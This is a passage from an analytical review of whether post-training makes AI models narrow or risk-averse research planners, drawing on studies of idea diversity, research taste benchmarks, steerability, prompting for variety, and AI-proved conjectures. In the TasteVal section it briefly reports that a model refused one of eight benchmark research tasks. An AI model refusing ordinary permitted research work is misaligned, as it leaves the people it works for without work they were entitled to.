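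One of these 12 concerned a method for adapting a language model without changing its weights. The authors recommended building the method into existing software for running and training models. Gemini 3 Pro agreed, because this would show the method was useful in practice. GPT-5.2 Pro called that step engineering and chose to test whether the method generalised, which could show the paper's central claim to be wrong.

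Another question was based on Si and colleagues' study, in which reinforcement learning had made a model's research ideas simpler and less varied. Si and colleagues recommended improving the agent that turns ideas into code, so that it could carry out more complex ones. GPT-OSS 120B chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to redesign the training objective instead, reasoning that over 90% of the ideas already ran but the best ones hadn't improved. Both choices were aimed at getting better ideas and differed in which obstacle they addressed, so neither looks risk-averse.

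Researchers could test for caution by asking experts to estimate each option's probability of success, p, and the value of that success, v. They could then fit the models' choices to

log-odds of choosing A over B = k [log(p_A/p_B) + λ log(v_A/v_B)],

where k measures how consistently a model follows its own preferences and λ how much it cares about the size of a success. A planner that maximises expected value has λ = 1, the square-root planner has λ = 0.5, and one that only counts successes has λ = 0. For the projects in the A-or-B example, the first term in the brackets is 2.9 and the logarithm multiplying λ is −3.7, so any planner with λ below about 0.8 would choose A. Asking the models for their own estimates of p would show whether bad forecasts were to blame instead. Trehan and Chopra have published their questions, so others could also run this test on the Olmo 3 checkpoints from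 each stage of post-training.

### Ideas that stay close to their starting papers

When models come up with their own ideas, they tend to stay close to what they have just read. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from medicine to sociology. They combined five language models with five agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. Each run started from five related papers, and every framework prompted the model for novel ideas.

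Like Karouzos and colleagues, Tang and Yang compared texts by their distance in meaning. They measured breadth as the average distance between ideas in the same research area, and exploration distance as how far an idea lies from the average of its five starting papers. The human comparison was the starting papers themselves for breadth, and later papers that cited at least one starting paper for exploration distance.

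| | Breadth | Distance from starting papers |
|---|---|---|
| **Human papers** | 0.599 | 0.410 |
| **All AI ideas** | 0.554 | 0.322 |
| Single prompt, no literature search | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| ResearchAgent (plans and checks in stages) | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| AI Scientist (criticises and revises its ideas) | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| Co-Scientist (runs a tournament of hypotheses) | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| Agent Laboratory (agents discuss in different roles) | 0.541 | 0.382 |
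| GPT-5.4 | 0.518 | 0.289 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.562 | 0.314 |
| Hermes 4 14B | 0.553 | 0.318 |
| Qwen3 35B | 0.572 | 0.319 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.545 | 0.337 |

The AI ideas were about 8% less broad than the human papers and 21% closer to the starting papers. Combining models didn't make the ideas as broad as the human papers, because the average distance between ideas from two different models was 0.570, below the human figure.

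The choice of framework affected distance more than the choice of model did. Agent Laboratory's ideas were almost as far from the starting papers as human ideas were, whereas ideas from a single prompt stayed much closer. The framework can therefore offset much of a model's tendency to stay close. But Agent Laboratory also had the lowest breadth of any framework, so its ideas seem to have moved away from the starting papers in similar directions.

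The human papers' distance from the starting papers may be too demanding a standard. A later paper counts as follow-on work if it cites just one of the five starting papers, perhaps only for a statistical technique, while the agents had to develop an idea from all five. Some of the human papers will be far away because they are about a different topic. The breadth comparison avoids this problem, and the AI ideas were still narrower, though the gap was smaller.

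When the AI ideas departed from the starting papers, they usually changed the method. About 90% included a method that none of the five papers had used, but only 10.5% addressed a new research question. We can't tell whether this is unusual without the same figures for human follow-on papers, since most scientists also spend years on the same few questions.

The *TASTE* experiments suggest one reason models might keep the question they start with. Baig and colleagues showed models pairs of proposals with the questions that had prompted them, and told the models not to focus on how well each proposal answered its question. When both proposals came from the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that they had focused on this anyway. Removing the question raised the models' agreement with the experts by 17 percentage points, although this test had only 18 pairs. Post-training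 teaches models to answer what the user asked. If this makes them stay within the topic of a prompt, they could propose narrow research without being risk-averse. Testing this would require comparing models before and after instruction tuning.

Tang and Yang's study is best suited to detecting cases where bold ideas never came up, but it doesn't prove that they didn't, because a framework or model may have produced one and dropped it before giving its final answer. Several of the frameworks rate ideas for feasibility along the way, which could remove risky ones. But those reviews can't be the main reason ideas stayed close to the starting papers, because the single prompt has no separate review stage and its ideas stayed closest.

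Trehan and Chopra's results also suggest that the closeness arises when models generate ideas rather than when they choose between them. In 64 of their 80 pairs, the authors' step was closer in meaning to the project description. Models consistently chose the other step in 25% of those cases, compared with 30% when the other step was closer, so closeness made little difference to which step they chose. However, the two studies used different models, and the steps in most of Trehan and Chopra's pairs differed only slightly in closeness.

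### Why distant ideas aren't necessarily risky

An idea can be far in meaning from its starting papers and still be almost certain to work. Given five papers on battery chemistry, an agent could propose a survey of how drivers charge their electric cars, which would be easy to complete. If the agent instead proposed the same battery design as the papers but claimed it would last ten times longer, the idea would be very close in meaning and very likely to fail.

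In their survey of scientists, Bao and colleagues found that distance in meaning is a poor measure even of novelty. One automatic measure scored each hypothesis by how far its meaning was from the problem description. When the researchers used it to guess which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel, they were right about half the time, as expected by chance. Other common measures, such as counting new word combinations, did no better.

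Perceived risk did rise with a hypothesis's distance from the scientist's own hypothesis, as opposed to its distance from the problem. On a scale from 1 to 9, an increase of 0.1 in similarity to the scientist's hypothesis was associated with a rise of about 0.34 points in probability and a fall of about 0.32 in novelty. The scientists had already committed to their own hypotheses, so they may have overestimated how likely similar ones were to be true.

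Narrow ideas aren't necessarily less valuable. Tang and Yang estimated each idea's potential impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. On average, AI ideas scored 0.387 and human follow-on papers scored 0.492. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest ideas of the five models, yet it scored 0.472, about the same as the human papers in its comparison, which scored 0.464. The estimate is rough, because it correlated only weakly with actual citations when tested on human papers (a rank correlation of 0.155). It also doesn't measure an idea's chance of success, so the study can't show whether any of these models gave up expected value for a better chance of success.

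### Scientists prefer probable hypotheses

Bao and colleagues' survey also shows how human scientists weigh probability against novelty. They took 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and extracted from each the problem its authors set out to explain. One problem was why people repay small loans more reliably when a whole group is responsible for them, and the preprint's hypothesis was that group members watch and pressure one another. Twenty-six language models proposed their own hypotheses without seeing the human one, and each scientist received five model hypotheses that differed clearly in meaning. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

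The scientists rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt it. The analysis compared hypotheses rated by the same person, so harsh or generous raters wouldn't affect the result. Each extra point for probability went with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to adopt, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis therefore had to be about 2.6 points more novel to make up for being one point less probable.

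Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists are risk-averse, but these figures don't establish it. Expected value also rises with probability, so a scientist indifferent to risk would still prefer the more probable of two equally valuable hypotheses. To show risk aversion, the survey would have needed ratings of how much each hypothesis would be worth if true. Novelty is a poor substitute, because a useless result can be more surprising than one that leads to a new drug.

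Scientists in biology and medicine gave the most weight to a hypothesis's probability, about 0.33, compared with 0.27 for social scientists. Bao and colleagues suggest that failed experiments cost more in the life sciences, which would make some of the preference for probable hypotheses sensible.

This preference gives a human baseline for judging models. A model that favours likely hypotheses over surprising ones may be no more conservative than the scientists in the survey. It could also have learned this preference before post-training, because scientists who share it wrote many of the papers in its training data.

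The survey can show which kinds of ideas models rarely come up with. It can't show whether the models' hypotheses were safer than human ones, because the scientists rated only AI-generated hypotheses. It also can't show risk aversion or success counting in the models, because they proposed hypotheses rather than choosing among them.

A null hypothesis predicts that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Human authors seldom proposed null hypotheses, and every model proposed them even less often, including research agents that could search the web. Bao and colleagues attribute this to positive results being much easier to publish, so models see few examples in the scientific literature of null hypotheses being tested.

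Many null hypotheses are likely to be true. Most food supplements, for example, probably don't affect most diseases. A model that selected hypotheses only for their likelihood of being true would therefore propose more null hypotheses, so their absence is not good evidence of caution. A preference for publishable positive results could explain the absence, and so could imitation of the literature, which requires no post-training.

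### Why reasoning models can look both varied and repetitive

Bao and colleagues found that ordinary chat models proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper. Models that reason before answering proposed hypotheses that differed more from one another, from the chat models' and from the human ones. The study couldn't establish whether the reasoning models covered a wider or narrower range than people did.

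This seems to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, in which the Olmo 3 "Think" model lost most of its base model's diversity during SFT. But they compared Think with its base model, while Bao and colleagues compared reasoning models with other post-trained models. A reasoning model can be slightly more varied than a chat model even if both are far less varied than the base, as with the final Think and Instruct models.

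The two studies also measured different kinds of variety. Karouzos and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly on the same prompt. Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses from different models, and also measured how widely one model's hypotheses spread across many papers. Suppose o3, DeepSeek R1 and o1 each gave a different explanation for why groups repay loans, but each repeated its own explanation when asked again. Comparing the three models would show variety, even though sampling any one of them repeatedly would not.

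A laboratory might get more distinct ideas by asking several reasoning models once each than by sampling one a hundred times. Bao and colleagues' result can't be credited to reasoning training alone, because the reasoning models also differed from the chat models in developer, data and size.

### Efficient experiments on a fixed problem

The results on experiment design are much more favourable to the models. In TasteVal, where Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency by how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given score:

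compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours.

If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. The figure covers seven of the benchmark's eight tasks because the model refused the eighth.

TasteVal measures skill, which doesn't show whether a model is bold or timid. *TastyBench* (2025), a post about measuring research taste, separates strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal gives the model the problem, so a model that would always choose the easiest problem could still score very well.

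A model can still take more or less risk in how it approaches the problem, and the benchmark's rules partly encourage risk-taking. A failed experiment uses computing time but doesn't lower the final score, because the model submits only one of its solutions at the end. Trying a risky method early and returning to a standard one if that fails can therefore be a good plan.

By contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn's use of the geometric mean favours consistent researchers, because it gives heavy weight to bad runs. Suppose one researcher has a multiplier of 2 in every run, while another has 8 in half the runs and 0.25 in the rest. The second has a higher ordinary average, about 4.1, but a geometric mean of only 1.4, so the steady researcher ranks higher. A run also earns no extra credit on this measure for far exceeding the score it is compared with. The models weren't told to maximise the multiplier,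 but these scoring choices affect which models look best.

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how original the solutions were. Claude Fable 5.0 sorted 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes: tuned versions of an existing recipe, new combinations of published parts, combinations with at least one part changed by the model, and solutions with a newly invented part. Models that did poorly mostly submitted tuned recipes. In runs that reached at least half the expert's efficiency, most submissions were new combinations.

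None of the 540 submissions contained a newly invented part. The researchers also checked about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs, including failed ones, and found none either. So the models weren't inventing new parts and then discarding them in favour of safer ones. But the human experts didn't submit any inventions either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were new combinations and 8% changed at least one part. With 40 hours of GPU time and a clear score to improve, combining known methods may be the best strategy.

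Real research often has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the human experts had been able to see the score. If the drop is real, the main results overstate how well these models would do on open-ended problems, but it would still be a loss of skill rather than evidence of caution.

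Of the four studies, TasteVal comes closest to testing whether models make bad forecasts. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones. A simple rule that predicts no change from the last score had an average error of 0.61, measured relative to how much scores had been changing in that run. Random variation between repeated runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible, and the best models closed roughly half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21.

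That measure counts overestimates and underestimates equally, so it can't show whether models are too pessimistic about unusual experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn could use the same data to check this by comparing the direction of the errors for tuned recipes and for more original experiments. A model that consistently underestimated the scores of the more original experiments might therefore avoid them even if it weren't risk-averse.

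## Whether a prompt can undo the caution

A model that proposes safe research when the user hasn't said what they want may still propose bold research on request. A request for "a research project" leaves out the user's circumstances, and project A is a reasonable answer for someone who can run only one project. If the user adds that they can fund twenty and care only about the best result, project B becomes the right answer. On this view, safe planning is only a default that one sentence in the prompt is enough to change.

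Post-training may even make that sentence work better, because it teaches models to follow instructions. On the investors' risk questionnaire, for example, instruction tuning made Llama and Qwen respond more strongly to aggressive and cautious prompts. People who build research agents also write the agents' prompts, so a timid default would matter little to them. The argument fails only if post-training has also damaged a model's ability to plan boldly when asked.

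### Narrow defaults and lost steerability

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training can cause that kind of damage. They distinguish default collapse, where a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, where the model gets worse at adopting another perspective on request. A chatbot that suggests recipes with meat, but switches when the user mentions being vegan, has a narrow default and good steerability.

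Their main experiment used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that express opposite sides of one of six cultural values. Uncertainty avoidance is the value closest to an attitude to risk. One of its questions is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model to prefer one side and another copy to prefer the opposite side. They then tested the copies on new questions with three kinds of prompt. They used a neutral prompt to measure the default. In the second, they told the model to answer according to one side, and in the third, they described one side and asked which action matched it. They counted a question as steerable, or as recognised, only if the model got it right for both sides.

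The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 after SFT.

| | Picks the trained side by default | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After training towards one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition only | 90% | 95% | 94% |

After the one-sided training, the model chose the trained side almost regardless of its instructions. Dierking and colleagues examined whether it could still recognise which action fitted the requested view. On most of the questions where it didn't follow the instructions, it could not. Less often, it recognised the right action but didn't choose it.

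The repair used only questions about which action matched a description, and never told the model to act on the answer. The model became steerable again, but it still preferred the trained side when the prompt didn't specify a view. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task.

If caution training worked like this, telling a model to be bold could fail because the model could no longer identify the bold project. The copy trained to prefer predictability was steerable on no more than 0.9% of questions. But a fixed itinerary isn't worth less on average than an open one, so even this copy had not learned to give up expected value for safety.

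Steerability fell more when the researchers trained with a weaker KL penalty. When they used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed almost completely at every setting. Steerability stayed above 80% with a penalty weight (β) of 2, but fell below 25% with a β of 0.05, which is within the range that Slocum and colleagues describe as usual. So a model with an extremely narrow default can still be easy to steer, but ordinary training settings don't guarantee that it will be.

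Models also kept more of their steerability when they answered in their own words, as they would when writing a research plan. A judge model scored those answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully takes the requested side. When the instructions asked for the side that training opposed, Llama's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Its written answers still leaned toward the requested side on average, although its multiple-choice answers almost never did.

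This training was much more one-sided than ordinary post-training, which combines many goals and includes a lot of practice at following instructions. OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-4.1 mini before the experiment, and the model still started out highly steerable towards either side, so OpenAI's training had evidently not destroyed that ability. Models may be harder to steer on other topics, since Llama was steerable on only 46% of political survey questions before any one-sided training. Dierking and colleagues also cite a study by Sorensen and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

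Researchers could run the recognition test on research plans by showing a model two proposals and asking which has the lower chance of success and the larger payoff. A model that can't tell needs the odds in its prompt. If a model can tell but still recommends the safe project when told to maximise expected value, the problem is how it chooses between them.

### Asking for more varied ideas

Bolder research from a model can mean more varied ideas, riskier choices between ideas, or persistence once a project has begun. A prompt that achieves one may not achieve the others, and most of the evidence is about variety.

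Zhang and colleagues, who blame typicality bias for much of the lost variety, propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. The prompt asks for several answers, each with a probability, instead of one answer. Their reasoning is that a model trained to give its most typical response will answer a request for a joke with its most typical joke. When the request is for a distribution of jokes, the most typical response is itself a spread of jokes, similar to what the base model would produce. Adapted to research, the prompt might be:

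> Propose five projects that could answer this question, and give the probability of each proposal. Choose only proposals with a probability below 0.10.

Lowering the limit makes the answers more varied. The probability is how likely the model is to give that proposal, not how likely the project is to succeed, so the prompt isn't a direct request for risk.

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at each stage of post-training. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With an ordinary request for one poem, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30%. After DPO, verbalized sampling therefore kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, while the ordinary request kept less than a quarter.

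Much of the benefit can come from simply asking for a list. Human raters scored the differences between pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | List of five | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The list accounted for nearly all of the improvement for jokes but made almost no difference for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions to compare verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 87% of the possibilities with verbalized sampling and 93% with the plain request. A small Llama model did very slightly better with verbalized sampling.

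The extra variety helped in at least one technical task. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths problems using each kind of prompt, then fine-tuned smaller models on worked solutions to them. The smaller models averaged 36.1% on maths benchmarks with problems from verbalized sampling, 34.3% with problems from lists and 30.6% with problems written one at a time. They averaged 32.8% before this training, so training on the least varied problems made them worse.

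The largest test on research ideas is *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation*. It covers more than 300,000 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated from scientific keywords at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Raising effort from low to high increased the average distance in meaning between ideas on the same keyword by 13% to 36%. Verbalized sampling at low effort produced ideas at least as diverse as those from the ordinary prompt at high effort, while using 80% to 100% fewer reasoning tokens per idea.

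More reasoning and a different prompt also led to distinguishable sets of ideas, so a laboratory might gain by using both. But the quality ratings came from models, and nobody carried out the ideas. The distances don't show whether the additional ideas included more valuable projects or just more topics.

Prompts can reduce variety too. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied agents that enter machine-learning competitions. The agents' normal prompts included instructions to take a different approach each time and to propose one simple idea, two moderately complex ones and two advanced ones. The researchers replaced these with instructions to propose similar ideas. Across 22 tasks, the agents' first ideas became less varied and their results got worse, even with the same underlying model.

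Supplying background reading can unintentionally have a similar effect. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compared ideas from models given papers to read with ideas from models given none. Even with reasoning switched on, reading papers reduced the variety of ideas within each set by 17% to 25%, depending on how the system selected the papers. Using different papers for different attempts restored variety that repeated attempts with the same papers did not. An agent that always starts from the same five papers may therefore look more conventional than its model is.

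Prompts may not recover everything that post-training removes. Tang and Yang's agents were told to be novel and still produced narrower ideas than human researchers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time alone can't restore the diversity that Olmo 3 lost in training. They tried removing the written-out reasoning, which is a different change from asking for several answers at once, as verbalized sampling does. But the Tülu results partly support their conclusion. Although some of the lost diversity may have been low-quality poems, verbalized sampling left a third of the base model's diversity unrecovered.

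*PRISM* (2026) cites Karouzos and colleagues' findings to argue for changing the model itself so that it can vary its answers on demand. Like Dierking and colleagues' repair, this approach uses a little more training to make later steering easier. If prompts alone prove too weak for research planning, developers would still not have to go back to a base model.

### Asking for riskier choices

More varied ideas aren't necessarily riskier. In the study of 300,000 ideas, the judges' ratings of originality and feasibility didn't detectably change as the ideas became more diverse. If the added ideas had mostly been long shots, the feasibility ratings would probably have fallen, although "feasible" may just mean that an experiment is easy to run.

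Asking directly for boldness can even reduce variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly revised product ideas to make them bolder. After two revisions the ideas had a diversity score of 0.575, compared with 0.739 when a person chose the problem and an agent supplied the solution. People working without AI produced the most diverse ideas. The agent may have moved every idea towards the same kind of bold product. A funder who wants twenty independent long shots would gain little from ideas that similar.

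The subject of the research is much easier to change. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent lists possible research questions, chooses one, does the study and writes the paper. During 13 development runs, Fujimura repeatedly revised the one or two sentences that set the research area. When those sentences specified computer science, one model wrote 15 candidate questions, none about a social problem, and chose to study how to save computation in automated workflows. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting social problems that the agent could study with open data. With this prompt, the same model wrote 14 of its 15 questions about such problems and chose to study the monitoring of industrial chemicals in drinking water.

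Other instructions also changed between these runs, so the comparison isn't controlled. It concerns topics rather than risk, and a study of drinking water can be as cautious as a study of software. Still, a model that looks stuck on one kind of research may just be following cues in its prompt. In one run, 7 of 15 questions concerned compression, storage or caching, and Fujimura suspects that the agent took these topics from the storage and computing limits in its instructions. A small budget might similarly lead an agent to propose less ambitious ideas.

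Developers can also write the attitude to risk into the selection procedure. Fujimura's final instructions tell the agent to score each question from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, then select by the total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. Feasibility doesn't count towards the total, but the agent has to narrow and rescore any question that scores 2 or less for it. This rule would favour project B over project A as long as B looked feasible. But the agent does the scoring, so a model that underrates unusual projects could still give them low scores for impact.

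*Ground, Iterate, Trace* provides more evidence that the procedure matters. A system that builds proposals by editing a graph of concepts from earlier papers produced more novel methods than either a single prompt or The AI Scientist, an automated research system. When The AI Scientist used GPT-5.4, its ideas were the least original in the comparison. Both systems could use the same model, so at least some of the difference came from their procedures.

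None of these experiments tested whether a prompt makes a model choose a less certain project for its higher expected value. The closest evidence comes from decisions about money, and it conflicts. The same kind of prompt easily swayed Llama and Qwen but did not make Ouyang and colleagues' most cautious Mistral model take more risk.

A request to be bold is also less precise than a request to maximise expected value. Suppose a model can choose project C, which has a 1% chance of a result worth 40. C is worth only 0.4 on average, less than half as much as A. A model that takes "be bold" to mean "pick the least likely success" will choose C over both A and B. A good override would make it choose B over A and A over C. Any test should therefore include a project like C, because without one researchers could mistake a reckless model for a steerable one.

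### Hard problems that people assigned

In 2026, AI systems settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which does not look like timid research. One was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), using a non-public Anthropic model, found a complete proof during the third day of a run.

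The system didn't come up with the problem. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls posing it with Andris Ambainis in 2009. PSI's staff seem to have chosen it as a target, since they describe giving the system related problems afterwards.

The same was true on a larger scale at OpenAI. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, October 2026) presents a broad range of new results from one internal model. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

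Different companies have also picked the same famous problems. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the VP≠VNP conjecture on the same day in November. Theorists have treated that conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

A proof of an assigned problem shows that a model can do ambitious work, but it is little evidence of what the model would have chosen to work on. A model told to prove a conjecture will try whether it prefers ambitious problems or would have picked an easy exercise from a list.

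The boldness in these cases came largely from people. If each of OpenAI's 372 groups represents one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it received. The company accepted a high failure rate in return for some very valuable successes, as a funder does when backing many projects like B. A model could contribute to that strategy even if all its own choices were conservative.

These results rule out the idea that post-training leaves models unable or unwilling to attempt ambitious research. They also partly support the view that a prompt can easily override the caution, because a person who knows which problem matters can name it, but that won't work in fields where the hardest part is finding a worthwhile question.

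The models also had to choose how to attack each problem, and some of their choices were unconventional. OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote in a message that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code" (reproduced in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). TasteVal found no newly invented parts in its machine-learning experiments, but those tasks had standard methods that worked fairly well. On a famous open problem, the standard methods have already failed, so a model has no safe option.

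To learn about a model's preferences, researchers could give it all 4,000 problems and enough computing time to attempt fifty. They could first ask it to choose without guidance, then ask again, telling it to maximise the expected value of what it solves. Expert estimates of each problem's importance, together with the success rates from OpenAI's run, would show whether either set of choices was too safe.

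### Staying with an ambitious project

Persistence is harder to prompt for, because the instruction has to affect many decisions over hours or days. Suppose an agent asked to be ambitious has a 95% chance of keeping a difficult idea each time it might abandon it. If those decisions are independent, the idea has only a 36% chance of surviving twenty of them (0.95²⁰). An instruction that looks reliable in a single exchange could still fail in most long projects.

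Fujimura's first development run shows how early an agent can stop when it isn't asked to do more. The instructions didn't specify a research area or a procedure for selecting a question. The agent listed two candidate questions, chose an exact calculation for a classical probability problem, and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours.

In the final version, all five evaluation runs continued through experiments, a review by another model and a revised paper. By then the agent had a newer model, a 7,300-word instruction document and up to 12 hours to produce a draft. We can't tell which of these made the difference. An agent can also finish a paper by switching to an easier question, so a finished paper doesn't mean the agent persisted with an ambitious idea.

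PSI's three-day run is better evidence of persistence on something hard. But the target was fixed, and Lean, the program that checked the proof, could reject an incomplete or broken argument. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' six-day projects had much weaker feedback. They started with ambitious ideas but trusted small tests too much, so telling them to aim high would not have addressed their mistake. A more useful prompt would tell the agent to estimate, before each test, how often a good idea would fail it.

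The program that runs the agent can enforce some persistence without relying on the model to remember an instruction. In *FML-bench* (2025), two agent frameworks built around searching for solutions explored more widely than Claude Code and performed better overall. A developer could similarly have the program reserve part of the budget for the original idea. This would help if the evidence against the idea is weak but waste money if that evidence is strong, so the agent would still have to judge the evidence correctly.
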